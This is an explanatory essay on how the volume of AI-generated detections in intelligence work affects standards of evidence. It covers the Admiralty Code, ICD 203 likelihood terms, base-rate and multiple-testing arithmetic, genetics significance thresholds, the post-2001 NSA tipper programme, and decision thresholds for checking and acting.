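# How AI-Driven Throughput Changes Standards of Evidence in Intelligence Analysis

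## Leads, evidence and judgements in intelligence work

Intelligence analysis turns scattered information about foreign governments, armed groups and individuals into judgements that officials and commanders can use. The information is nearly always incomplete and some of it is deliberately false, so analysts have long had to ask how much evidence is enough to report something and how much is enough to act on it. Their standards date from a time when people searched the material themselves, slowly, and rest on the assumption that somebody has already looked at it. That assumption no longer always holds, because AI systems now search images, intercepted messages and documents in bulk, and their throughput (the number of possible findings they produce in a given time) can exceed the number that competent people can check.

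Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an essay on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes all intelligence work as delegation, in which decision-makers have an intelligence service observe and interpret the world for them. For example, the service recruits someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations when a policymaker cannot, and it photographs enemy missiles that a military planner cannot inspect. Because decision-makers usually cannot check the result at first hand, they depend on the service for both the finding and an honest account of how good it is.

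### From collection to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled army depot. The photograph is raw collection. Nobody has yet claimed anything about it, and the only test applied so far is whether the depot was worth the satellite time.

A computer-vision program then marks one long vehicle in the picture as a possible missile launcher. That mark is a lead, which is information that gives a reason to look further but does not by itself support a conclusion. A flag is a lead that a machine produces when a record or image meets its criteria. A lead only has to be likely enough to be right to justify a reviewer's time, and that likelihood can be quite small. If a check takes two minutes and a missed launcher could sink a ship, a flag that is right one time in twenty may well be worth checking.

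An imagery analyst measures the vehicle in the picture, compares it with last month's pictures and reports that one vehicle, about twelve metres long and with the outline of a known launcher, was parked by the north gate at 09:40. At this stage, the evidence is sufficient if a colleague who never sees the picture can rely on the description and trace it back to its source. The report must include its provenance, the record of where the information came from and what people or programs did to it, but it does not have to explain what the vehicle is doing there.

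An all-source analyst has the job of explaining that. The analyst compares the imagery report with intercepts, accounts from human sources and the unit's past habits, then writes an assessment that the brigade is probably preparing to fire. At this stage it is harder to say how much evidence is enough. An assessment can be useful even when the evidence is thin, provided the analyst says so and lists what else might explain it, such as the vehicle being a decoy or in for repairs.

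A decision-maker then chooses how to act on the assessment. A commander might order another satellite pass, move ships out of range or bomb the depot, and an assessment that justifies another satellite pass can be far too weak to justify a bombing. US intelligence agencies do not recommend policy, so the decision-maker judges how much certainty an action requires, based on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

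People can easily lose track of which of these tests an item has passed. A flag on a screen can look much the same whether or not anyone has checked it, and there is less and less time to check it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite imagery but now see it within minutes, with target detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). In the depot case, the commander would then see the photograph and the flag together, possibly before any report or assessment exists.

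Edmondson, writing as a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain restraint, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. This is a practitioner's argument, not a measured finding. If he is right, an agency that watched only for obvious mistakes would notice the problem late.

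### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose 1,000 long vehicles are parked at depots like this one, of which 100 are launchers and 900 are trucks. Before anyone examines a particular vehicle, the probability that it is a launcher is 10%. This is the prior, the probability before new evidence. Here it comes from the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole set being searched.

The program runs over all 1,000. It flags 90 of the launchers and misses 10 (false negatives). It also flags 90 of the trucks (false positives). Of the 180 flags, 90 are correct, so the program's precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 50%.

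The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A launcher draws a flag 90% of the time and a truck 10% of the time, so the ratio for a flag is 9. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, says how far the flag should move an analyst:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives even odds, so the posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 50%. This equals the precision because both are the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers. Half the program's flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 90% of launchers and 90% of trucks correctly.

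Suppose a human source then says that the flagged vehicle is a launcher, and the source is five times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise from even to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Multiplying the odds by five is valid only if the flag and the source are independent, meaning that, whether or not the vehicle is a launcher, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. If the source heard about the flag from headquarters, the multiplier is close to 1 and the probability stays near 50%.

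### The Admiralty Code

A report from a human source may carry a grade in the Admiralty Code rather than a likelihood ratio. The grade consists of a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The code is named after the British naval authorities, and NATO forces and the US Army use closely related versions of it.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
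|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter is based on the source's history, and the number on whether the claim makes sense and fits what other sources report. The scheme rates the two separately because reliable sources sometimes pass on bad information and unreliable ones are sometimes right. A trusted agent's report of canteen gossip about the depot might get a B4. A stranger who walks into an embassy might get an F1 for an account that two separate intercepts confirm.

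F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a rating, which is different from having grounds for distrust. They are therefore not the lowest marks, although they come last in their columns. This matters for machine output. A detection program with no track record in this terrain is arguably an F, however well it did in its maker's tests, and a flag that nobody has compared with anything else is a 6, so the depot flag starts out as F6.

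Turning a grade into a probability is guesswork because the scheme attaches no numbers to "usually reliable" or "probably true". A mark of 1, which means other sources have confirmed the information, also needs care, because agreement among sources is much weaker evidence when they all drew on the same original.

### Intelligence Community Directive 203

The Admiralty Code grades individual reports, while Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets the American rules for finished analysis. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's eighteen intelligence organisations. James Clapper, then the director, signed the core text in January 2015 to replace a 2007 version. Later amendments reorganised the office that hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and made annual training in the standards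 compulsory.

Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and informed by all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods, including possible deception, the age of the information, and a source's access and motives.
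2. Express the uncertainty in major judgements and explain what causes it.
3. Keep the underlying information apart from the analyst's assumptions and judgements, and say what follows if an assumption proves wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations, above all where uncertainty is large or an improbable event would do great harm.
5. Show why the matter is relevant to the customer and what it implies.
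6. Argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge significant contrary information.
7. Explain how a judgement differs from earlier published ones, or is consistent with them.
8. Make the most accurate judgement that the information allows.
9. Use maps, tables and other visual material where they make the point better than text.

The directive sets no minimum number of sources and no probability below which an analyst must stay silent. Under its accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to lower their risk of being wrong. They may publish a weakly supported judgement as long as they make clear to the reader that the support is weak and why.

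Agencies also have latitude to fit the standards to each product's purpose, sources, production timeline and customers, so a two-page warning written overnight does not have to look like a national estimate. The directive does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much latitude applies to a product that a machine assembles in seconds. The requirement to describe methods would seem to cover a detection program's known error rates. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* reports that a separate ODNI standard, on how intelligence products cite publicly and commercially available information, gives the growing usefulness of AI as one reason for new rules.

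On likelihood the directive is much more exact. Analysts who put a probability into words must choose from one of two sets of terms, each tied to the same percentages:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
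| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A product that mixes the two sets must carry a disclaimer saying that the terms mean the same thing. The bands vary in width. They also share endpoints, so an analyst can call an 80% judgement either "likely" or "very likely". The assessment that the vehicle at the depot was a launcher went from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance" once the program flagged it, and then to "very likely" with the human source's report.

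Likelihood describes the world, while analytic confidence rates how sound the basis for a judgement is. Under the directive, that rating may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Judgements with the same likelihood often differ in confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can put heads at 50% with high confidence, while an analyst who knows nothing about a depot might put a claim about it at 50% with almost none. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI bans stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the vehicle is very likely a launcher" breaks the rule. A compliant version would be "The vehicle is very likely a launcher. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one image and one source of unknown reliability."

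The directive gives percentages for likelihood but no comparable definition of high, moderate or low confidence. Machine learning adds another source of confusion, because engineers commonly use "confidence" to mean the score a program gives its own label, so a box around a vehicle might read "launcher, 0.93". At best, that number estimates likelihood, often poorly. It does not indicate whether the program had suitable training data or whether the image is three years old.

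### How much machines now produce

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). This label is the clearest official sign that machine output has moved beyond leads. In June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that no human hands had touched these products, as Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported. He said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so that they could ask further questions.

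Whitworth said the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the "exploitation" (interpreting the image) or only the dissemination. Software fills in the matrix from the details of each product. This provenance is useful, and is roughly what the standard on describing methods requires. As Whitworth described it, however, the matrix records who or what did the work, so a reader would still need to know the program's precision to judge how far to trust the result. He also named targeting, warning and navigation safety as areas where a human may need to double-check the model.

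The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said at an event on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), whose reporter attended. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report written with no human involvement, and a news story reproduced in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* called it "autonomous". The event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security nonprofit, used the milder "AI-assisted" in its own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. None of these accounts gives the report's subject. The safest reading is that a machine wrote the text, but the accounts don't say whether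 an analyst reviewed it before it went out, which is the question that matters for standards of evidence.

Ellis's plans for everyday work were more modest. Defense One quoted him as saying that AI "coworkers" would draft key judgements, flag trends for human analysts and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. In June his superior, John Ratcliffe, promised fast and aggressive adoption but likewise insisted that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*).

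Officials report large volumes of detections but do not count them in the same way. In May 2025 Whitworth spoke of sifting "millions of detectors" (presumably a slip for "detections") a day, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI Whitworth says* (2025). Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that NGA Maven, its object-detection programme, produces "millions of detections", but he did not give a period. He put the programme's active users at over 30,000 and said that automated tools now do about 30% of basic analytic work. If the agency's roughly 15,000 geospatial professionals had to look at every detection, even two million a day would come to more than 130 each. Bredenkamp (2026), who succeeded Whitworth, expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

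Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that the rate of key publications had risen nearly eightfold over three years. He attributed the increase to a busy world and did not say that machines wrote them.

At the decision end, the best-known numbers come from the American air war on Iran in 2026. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform related to NGA's programme, and a data platform had together enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a matter of weeks. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* put the air war at 38 days, which works out at about 340 targets a day, and reported that users went through 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) daily. "Enabled" covers planning and coordination as well as finding targets, so the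 13,000 should not be read as a count of targets nominated by machines.

Markham told the subcommittee that Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. The testimony included no measure of accuracy, such as the share of detections that were correct.

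## What a match means when a machine searches everything

The reliability of a detection depends partly on how often the program makes mistakes and on what it searched. About half of a program's flags can be correct in one set of records and almost none in another. A commander therefore cannot know how far to trust any one detection from a count of them, such as the millions that Markham reported to Congress.

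### One tool, two searches

Suppose a tool searches travel and telephone records for members of an armed group. It flags 90% of members and 1% of everyone else, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, ten times that of the flag on the launcher at the depot.

An agency first runs the tool on 1,000 people who stayed in a town where the group trains recruits, then on a million people in a large city.

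| | 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | 100 |
| Base rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Correct flags | 9 | 90 |
| False flags | about 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | about 48% | about 0.9% |

The wider search finds ten times as many members but also raises a thousand times as many false flags. Precision fell because the agency chose the first 1,000 people for a good reason, and that reason was itself evidence. Size alone does not lower precision. If the city had contained 10,000 members, the base rate would again have been 1% and the precision 48%. Investigators usually start where they already suspect something, so widening a search mostly adds harmless records.

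More evidence can make up the loss. Before any check, the odds that a given person in the city is a member are 1 to 9,999. One flag raises them to about 1 to 111. A second, equally strong and independent check raises them to 81 to 100, a probability of about 45%, and a third such check raises them to about 73 to 1, or 99%. On the shorter list, two checks would have reached 99%.

Each check misses a tenth of the members who reach it, so requiring all three leaves only about 73 of the 100 members, along with one harmless person.

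*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that watches computers for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which touches about ten records. If the software flagged every break-in record and raised false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it raised false alarms on 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right.

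Missing some break-ins mattered much less. At the stricter false-alarm rate, detecting 70% of break-ins instead of 100% lowered the share of alarms that were correct only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such a system's performance depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intruders. In published tests, he found several detectors with false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to what he required.

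Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions, but his forecast depended only on a general trend. Faster computers would write more log records, and break-ins would probably not increase as quickly. The same concern applies to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose director expects its intake of data to more than triple. If launchers appear less often in the new images than in the old ones, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

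### The most striking of many results

A reader who knows that the base rate is low and sees every match the system flags can allow for it. Selection is harder to guard against, because the reader sees only the most striking result and may not know how many others the search discarded.

Suppose a program scores how closely each person's movements match those of a known courier, and one innocent person in 10,000 reaches a certain score by chance. If the program searches 1,000 innocent people, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will reach that score. If it searches a million, about 100 will, and the closest match may well be a one-in-a-million coincidence. If the program sends an analyst only the closest match's file, with the dates and cities lined up beside the courier's, the resemblance will look extraordinary.

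But the program would have found a match about as striking in a city with no courier. The fact that a search of a million people produced a striking match therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the city has a courier.

The same thing happens when a program compares one person with many patterns. If it tries 200 unrelated patterns that each fit 1% of innocent people, an innocent person has about an 87% chance of fitting at least one. An analyst who receives a single match therefore needs to know how many people the program searched and how many patterns it tried.

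### Corrections for many tests

The p-value is the probability that coincidence alone would produce a result at least this striking. Many scientists call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, 1,000 tests for things that do not exist will give about 50 significant results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of even one false positive in the batch stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But so strict a threshold also rejects many real effects.

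A gentler approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. If the rate is 5%, about 95% of reported findings should be right on average. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995:

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, q.
2. Rank the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
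3. Give each p-value a limit equal to its rank times q/m.
4. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit.
5. Report that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

With ten tests and q set at 0.05, it might go like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
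| 5 | 0.060 | 0.025 | No |
| 6–10 | above 0.060 | 0.030–0.050 | No |

The procedure reports the result at rank 3, even though it misses its own limit, because the result at rank 4 meets its limit. Bonferroni would keep only the top two. Unlike Bonferroni's, the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways.

For the million records, the procedure with q at 0.05 reports none of the 10,089 flags. Each flag has a p-value of 0.01, because 1% of harmless records draw a flag. The limit at the last flag is 10,089 × 0.05/1,000,000, or about 0.0005, which is about a twentieth of that p-value. The flags would pass only if the agency set q at about 0.99 and accepted that 99% of its findings would be false.

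This agrees with the precision of 0.9% in the table, but the agency did not need the base rate to work it out. It needed only the number of flags expected by chance, about 10,000, and the number the tool produced, 10,089. This is useful in intelligence, where the base rate is often unknown.

The Bonferroni correction suits a list on which one wrong name would be a disaster. For a list of leads, an agency could sensibly set q, the expected share of false matches it will accept, far above 0.05, depending on the resources each check takes.

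### How genetics raised its threshold

Geneticists faced this problem when scanning genomes became cheap. Before that, researchers usually studied candidate genes, which they picked because the genes' known biology suggested a role in a disease. They then tested whether patients carried particular variants of those genes more often than healthy people did.

Findings that linked particular genes to depression rarely held up. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014), a review, reports that a literature search returned more than 1,500 hits and that almost 200 genes had been tested, but few research groups agreed. Researchers had pooled the results for 26 of the genes, and seven of those reached p < 0.05. The review lists five pooled analyses of the best-known variant of the serotonin transporter gene, of which three were significant and two were not.

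*Number of risk genotypes is a risk factor for major depressive disorder* (2006) shows how a doubtful finding could look solid. The study tested 21 variants in 97 people with a history of depression and 85 volunteers without one. A different variant of the serotonin transporter gene stood out, with a p-value of 0.004. That would be impressive for a single test, but it misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0024 for 21 tests. The study also compared patients who responded to treatment with those who did not, so the true number of tests was higher. Both pooled analyses of that variant in the 2014 review found nothing significant.

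*Major Depressive Disorder* (2022) explains that small samples made matters worse, because individual variants have small effects that small studies usually miss. The likelihood ratio of a significant result is the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its chance of a false positive. According to the 2014 review, one pooled analysis of the transporter gene had a power of about 12%, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 at a 5% threshold. If one candidate gene in a hundred really mattered, a significant result would raise the probability for that gene from 1% to about 2.4%. An expert panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health eventually advised researchers to abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric conditions.

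Genome-wide association studies replaced candidate-gene studies. They test common variants across all of a person's DNA without choosing genes in advance. The usual threshold is a p-value of 5×10⁻⁸, or 1 in 20 million. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits Risch and Merikangas with proposing it. According to *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, the threshold was a response to the large number of false positives from those earlier candidate-gene studies.

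The 5×10⁻⁸ threshold comes from a Bonferroni correction, which here divides 0.05 by the number of effectively independent tests. There are fewer of these than there are variants, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and tests of neighbours partly repeat each other. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* sets out the calculation. An international survey of human variation had found that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounted to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which gives 900,000 tests. Rounding that up to a million and dividing 0.05 by it gives 5×10⁻⁸.

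*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) checked the figure by permutation, using British data. In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the labels that mark who is a patient, so that any remaining association is a coincidence, and record the smallest p-value in the scan. After many shuffles, they can find the threshold that the smallest p-value falls below in only 5% of scans. That threshold was about 7.2×10⁻⁸, close to the figure being checked.

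The threshold also depends on how wide the search is. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* (2026) describes a scan that included so many rare variants that the usual threshold was too lenient. After running the scan on 1,000 simulated traits, the researchers set the threshold at 7.17×10⁻⁹, about seven times stricter than usual.

Genome-wide scans started from a far lower base rate of real associations than experts had when they picked genes by hand, yet the scans' findings were more reliable. At 80% power, a result with a p-value below 5×10⁻⁸ has a likelihood ratio of 16 million. Even if only one variant in 100,000 matters, such a result is more than 99% likely to be real, provided that chance is the only source of error. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold* notes that studies miss many true signals because the threshold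 is so strict.

Journals came to expect replication, a repeat of the finding in people outside the original study, largely because chance is not the only source of error. If patients and healthy volunteers differ in ancestry, or a laboratory handled their samples differently, a harmless variant can get a p-value so small that correcting for many tests does not rule it out. Another team's sample is less likely to have the same fault. The significance threshold is also less strict in the repeat, because a team that tests ten findings in a new sample only has to correct for ten tests.

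### The NSA's leads after September 2001

Intelligence agencies have their own precedent for a very wide search. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect without a court order certain international calls and e-mails, and records of who had contacted whom. The NSA looked for people in the United States who were in contact with suspected terrorists abroad and sent those people's telephone numbers and e-mail addresses to the FBI. The FBI called these leads "tippers" and passed most of them to its field offices.

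Five inspectors general reviewed the programme in 2009, and the government released a redacted version of their full report in 2015. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) gives the most detailed account of the leads. In January 2006, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing the outcomes of a random sample of the leads received up to the end of 2005. About 12% were e-mail addresses and the rest were telephone numbers. The FBI counted 1.2% of the sample as "significant", meaning that the lead led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected terrorist or the development of an informant who could report on terrorists.

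The figure is rough. A lead did not count as significant merely because it caused a field office to open an investigation. The FBI had never sent 28% of the sample to field offices, and field offices had reported no result for another 22%. The analysts counted both groups as not significant, and without them the share would have been about 2.4%. However, at least one of the leads counted as significant contained information that the field office already had. A further FBI study of e-mail leads from August 2004 to January 2006 found no significant ones, although many of the related investigations were still open.

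The 1.2% is close to the 0.9% in the million-record example only by coincidence. The public version of the review does not give the NSA's error rates or the number of records it searched, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure came from a low base rate and how much from a weak test.

Interviews in Seattle suggest that the test was weak for some leads. Agents there found that several people had received calls from relatives abroad who had no telephone at home and used a prepaid service at a local shop. Someone involved in terrorism may have used the same number. The NSA could therefore have been right about both the terrorist and the call even if the person in Seattle was harmless. A stricter threshold for coincidence would not have fixed this, because the contact was real. The agents needed the kind of detail that one FBI supervisor complained was missing, such as who else used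 the foreign telephone and how often it had called. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones, and the Seattle calls illustrate what that can reveal.

The leads also changed the FBI's rules. Some agents worried that a bare contact did not justify opening a national security investigation. In October 2003 the attorney general left the threshold for an investigation in place but added a category with a lower one, the "threat assessment". The news site NWA Online reported in 2015 that the NSA's leads were the reason. In an assessment, agents searched databases and sometimes interviewed the phone's subscriber, but they could not explain what had prompted the questions. Field offices generally stored what they learned in FBI databases even when they found no link to terrorism.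 The FBI continued to use assessments after the programme ended, and Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), has reviewed those opened from 2018 through 2024.

Michael Hayden, then director of the NSA, told the inspectors general that the FBI had taken the leads for "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads". Mistaking a lead for evidence must have been easy when field agents could not know where the leads came from. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, said that a low percentage of hits was no reason to "dismiss the potency of a program".

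Mueller has a point, because whether a 1.2% success rate justifies the checks depends on the resources they take and the harm a missed attack would do. That reasoning does not help an agent decide what to think of one person about whom nothing else is known. The summary by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) concludes that the programme had value in some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The FBI's leaders judged the programme "of value", partly on the basis of the 1.2% study.

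### Questions that come before the search

An analyst might object that these corrections do not fit intelligence work. Geneticists test a million similar hypotheses, while an analyst asks whether one brigade is about to fire or one man is a courier. An event that happens once may also have no sensible p-value.

The objection is largely right when somebody asked the question before the search. Geneticists make the same argument. *Increased frequency of rare damaging variants in PLIN4* (2026) reports a link between a gene and anorexia with a p-value of about 1×10⁻⁵, far short of the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold. The researchers had narrowed their search to 32 candidate genes from a family study, so they corrected for 32 tests, and the result passed easily. *Increased burden of ultra-rare structural variants* (2020) used 5×10⁻⁸ for common variants and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for a separate group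 of 74 tests on very rare ones. An analyst who already suspects a man for good reasons and runs three checks on him should correct for three tests.

The objection fails when the question came from the search. "Is this man a courier?" seems to be about one particular man, but if a program picked him out of a million people, the analyst would have asked the same thing about whoever scored highest. In the earlier example, a flagged person has a 48% chance of being a member if he came from the short list and a 0.9% chance if he came from the city at large, yet the two files may look identical when they reach an analyst.

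Having few hypotheses does not make them good ones, either. Candidate-gene researchers each tested a few specific genes, chosen for plausible biological reasons, but the field as a whole tested hundreds, and most of the proposed explanations were wrong. An intelligence agency with a thousand analysts, each pursuing a handful of hunches, could easily have the same problem.

The lack of a p-value is a difficulty, but an agency can often estimate how often a match occurs by coincidence by running the same search on cases where there should be nothing to find, much as Dudbridge and Gusnanto did with shuffled labels. Suppose a program warns that a brigade is about to fire because fuel deliveries have risen and its radios have gone quiet. If the program also gives that warning in 40 of 200 past weeks in which the brigade was only training, the warning is weak evidence, however few hypotheses the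 analyst considered.

This does not work for events with almost no precedents, such as a surprise invasion, where the analyst has to rely on judgement. The analyst can still report how many records the program searched, how many patterns it tried and whether anyone suspected the subject beforehand. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their methods, which seems hard to do for a machine search without those three facts.

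## How much evidence is enough for inquiry, belief and action

How much evidence an agency should require for a flag depends on what the evidence has to justify. An arrest or an air strike needs far more than an hour of a reviewer's time, which needs very little. The same principle applies when AI systems produce thousands of flags. The agency may then be tempted to accept less evidence for each one because nobody has time to gather more, or to demand more because so many flags turn out to be wrong.

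### Why a longer queue leaves a belief unchanged

The argument for ignoring volume when forming a belief follows from Bayes' rule:

1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence determines how far it should move a belief.
2. The prior determines where the belief starts, and nothing else affects where it ends up.
3. The number of other leads awaiting review is not part of the likelihood ratio or the prior.
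4. Volume alone therefore changes no probability, so it cannot change how much evidence is enough for a given degree of belief.

The flagged vehicle at the depot had a 50% chance of being a launcher, and that chance does not change if the agency adds pictures of thirty more depots and the queue grows by several thousand flags.

The third premise is the weak one. If an analyst receives a file because its score beat 10,000 others, the size of the search is part of the evidence, and the likelihood ratio has to reflect it. Widening a search can also lower the prior, as it did when the same tool moved from searching a short list to searching a whole city. But an analyst who has allowed for the selection and the base rate should not discount the flag again for being one of many.

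Errors that share a cause are harder to handle. Suppose the program is normally right about half the time, but reviewers check 40 other flags from the same morning and find that 38 are trucks under a new kind of tarpaulin. The analyst should now trust the unchecked flag much less, even though nobody has looked at that vehicle again. A sudden jump in the number of flags can also be informative, but it could mean either a software fault or a real mobilisation.

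Opponents can also exploit a program once they know what it looks for. In the original example, the program flagged 90 of 100 launchers and 90 of 900 trucks. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that are as likely to be flagged as real launchers, the program will produce 270 flags, and only a third of them will be correct. The number of flags rises by half, but the share that are correct falls from a half to a third because the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 5 and the base rate drops slightly.

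The premise that throughput changes standards of evidence therefore holds only in a narrower form. Once an analyst knows the base rate, the program's current error rates and how the lead was chosen, the length of the queue is no further evidence about the lead. Analysts rarely know all of that, so a sharp rise in volume is a good reason to measure the error rates again. Hurried reviewers may also do weaker checks, which have lower likelihood ratios.

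### When a lead is worth checking

Volume does change which leads deserve a reviewer's time. A lead is worth following up when

pB > c + λ

Here p is the probability that the lead is correct, B is the value of a true find and c is the cost of a check. The last term, λ (lambda), is the net value of the best use the agency would otherwise make of a scarce review slot, which economists call a shadow price. If there are enough reviewers for every worthwhile lead, λ is zero.

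The search of a million city records produced 10,089 flags, of which 90 were correct, so each flag has about a 0.9% probability of being correct. If a check takes one hour and the agency values finding a member of the armed group as highly as 500 hours of its reviewers' time, a lead is worth checking when that probability is above 1/500, or 0.2%. Every flag meets this threshold, but the agency can check only 1,000 of them.

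If reviewers cannot tell the flags apart, they can only pick 1,000 at random and will find about nine of the 90 members. Suppose that an easily checked clue, such as a past stay in the town where the group trains recruits, picks out 1,000 flags that include 60 of the members. Each of those flags has a 6% probability of identifying a member, compared with about 0.33% for each of the rest.

| | Flags | Slots | λ, in hours | Follow-up threshold | Members found |
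|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reviewers | 10,089 | 10,089 | 0 | 0.2% | 90 of 90 |
| Too few, flags all alike | 10,089 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.9% | about 9 of 90 |
| Too few, flags ranked | 10,089 | 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.33% | 60 of 90 |
| Ranked, second city added | 20,178 | 1,000 | 29 | 6% | about 60 of 180 |

When the flags are ranked, the agency gives up less by using a slot, because the leads left over are worth less. Adding a second city of the same make-up raises the threshold for checking a flag about eighteenfold. There are now 2,000 flags, each with a probability of 6%, and slots for only half of them, so 1,000 people whom the agency would have checked a week earlier go unchecked. Their probability is still 6%, because leaving a file unopened for lack of time is no evidence for or against the person.

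The example ignores that some checks take more work than others. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013), a legal economist at Harvard, considers when a court or agency should continue a case after a first look. Kaplow imagines one case with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 that is worth continuing and another with a ratio of 3.7 that is not, perhaps because the second would take far more work. A queue sorted only by the program's score would put those two in the wrong order.

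He also counts the burden that continuing a case places on innocent people. In the city, 9,999 of the 10,089 checks would fall on harmless people. If a check includes questioning someone at home, and the agency counts that intrusion as five more hours of work, c rises to six hours. The average flag is worth about four and a half hours, so it would fail the test even with unlimited reviewers.

### When a judgement justifies action

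Acting on a false judgement and failing to act on a true one are both costly. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability p is above

cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a mistaken arrest is nine times as bad as leaving a member free, the action threshold is a 90% probability of membership. In the city, a flag and a second independent check brought the probability to only about 45%, and a third check brought it to 99%. A person can therefore be well worth an hour's checking after the flag alone, but the evidence justifies an arrest only once all three results are in.

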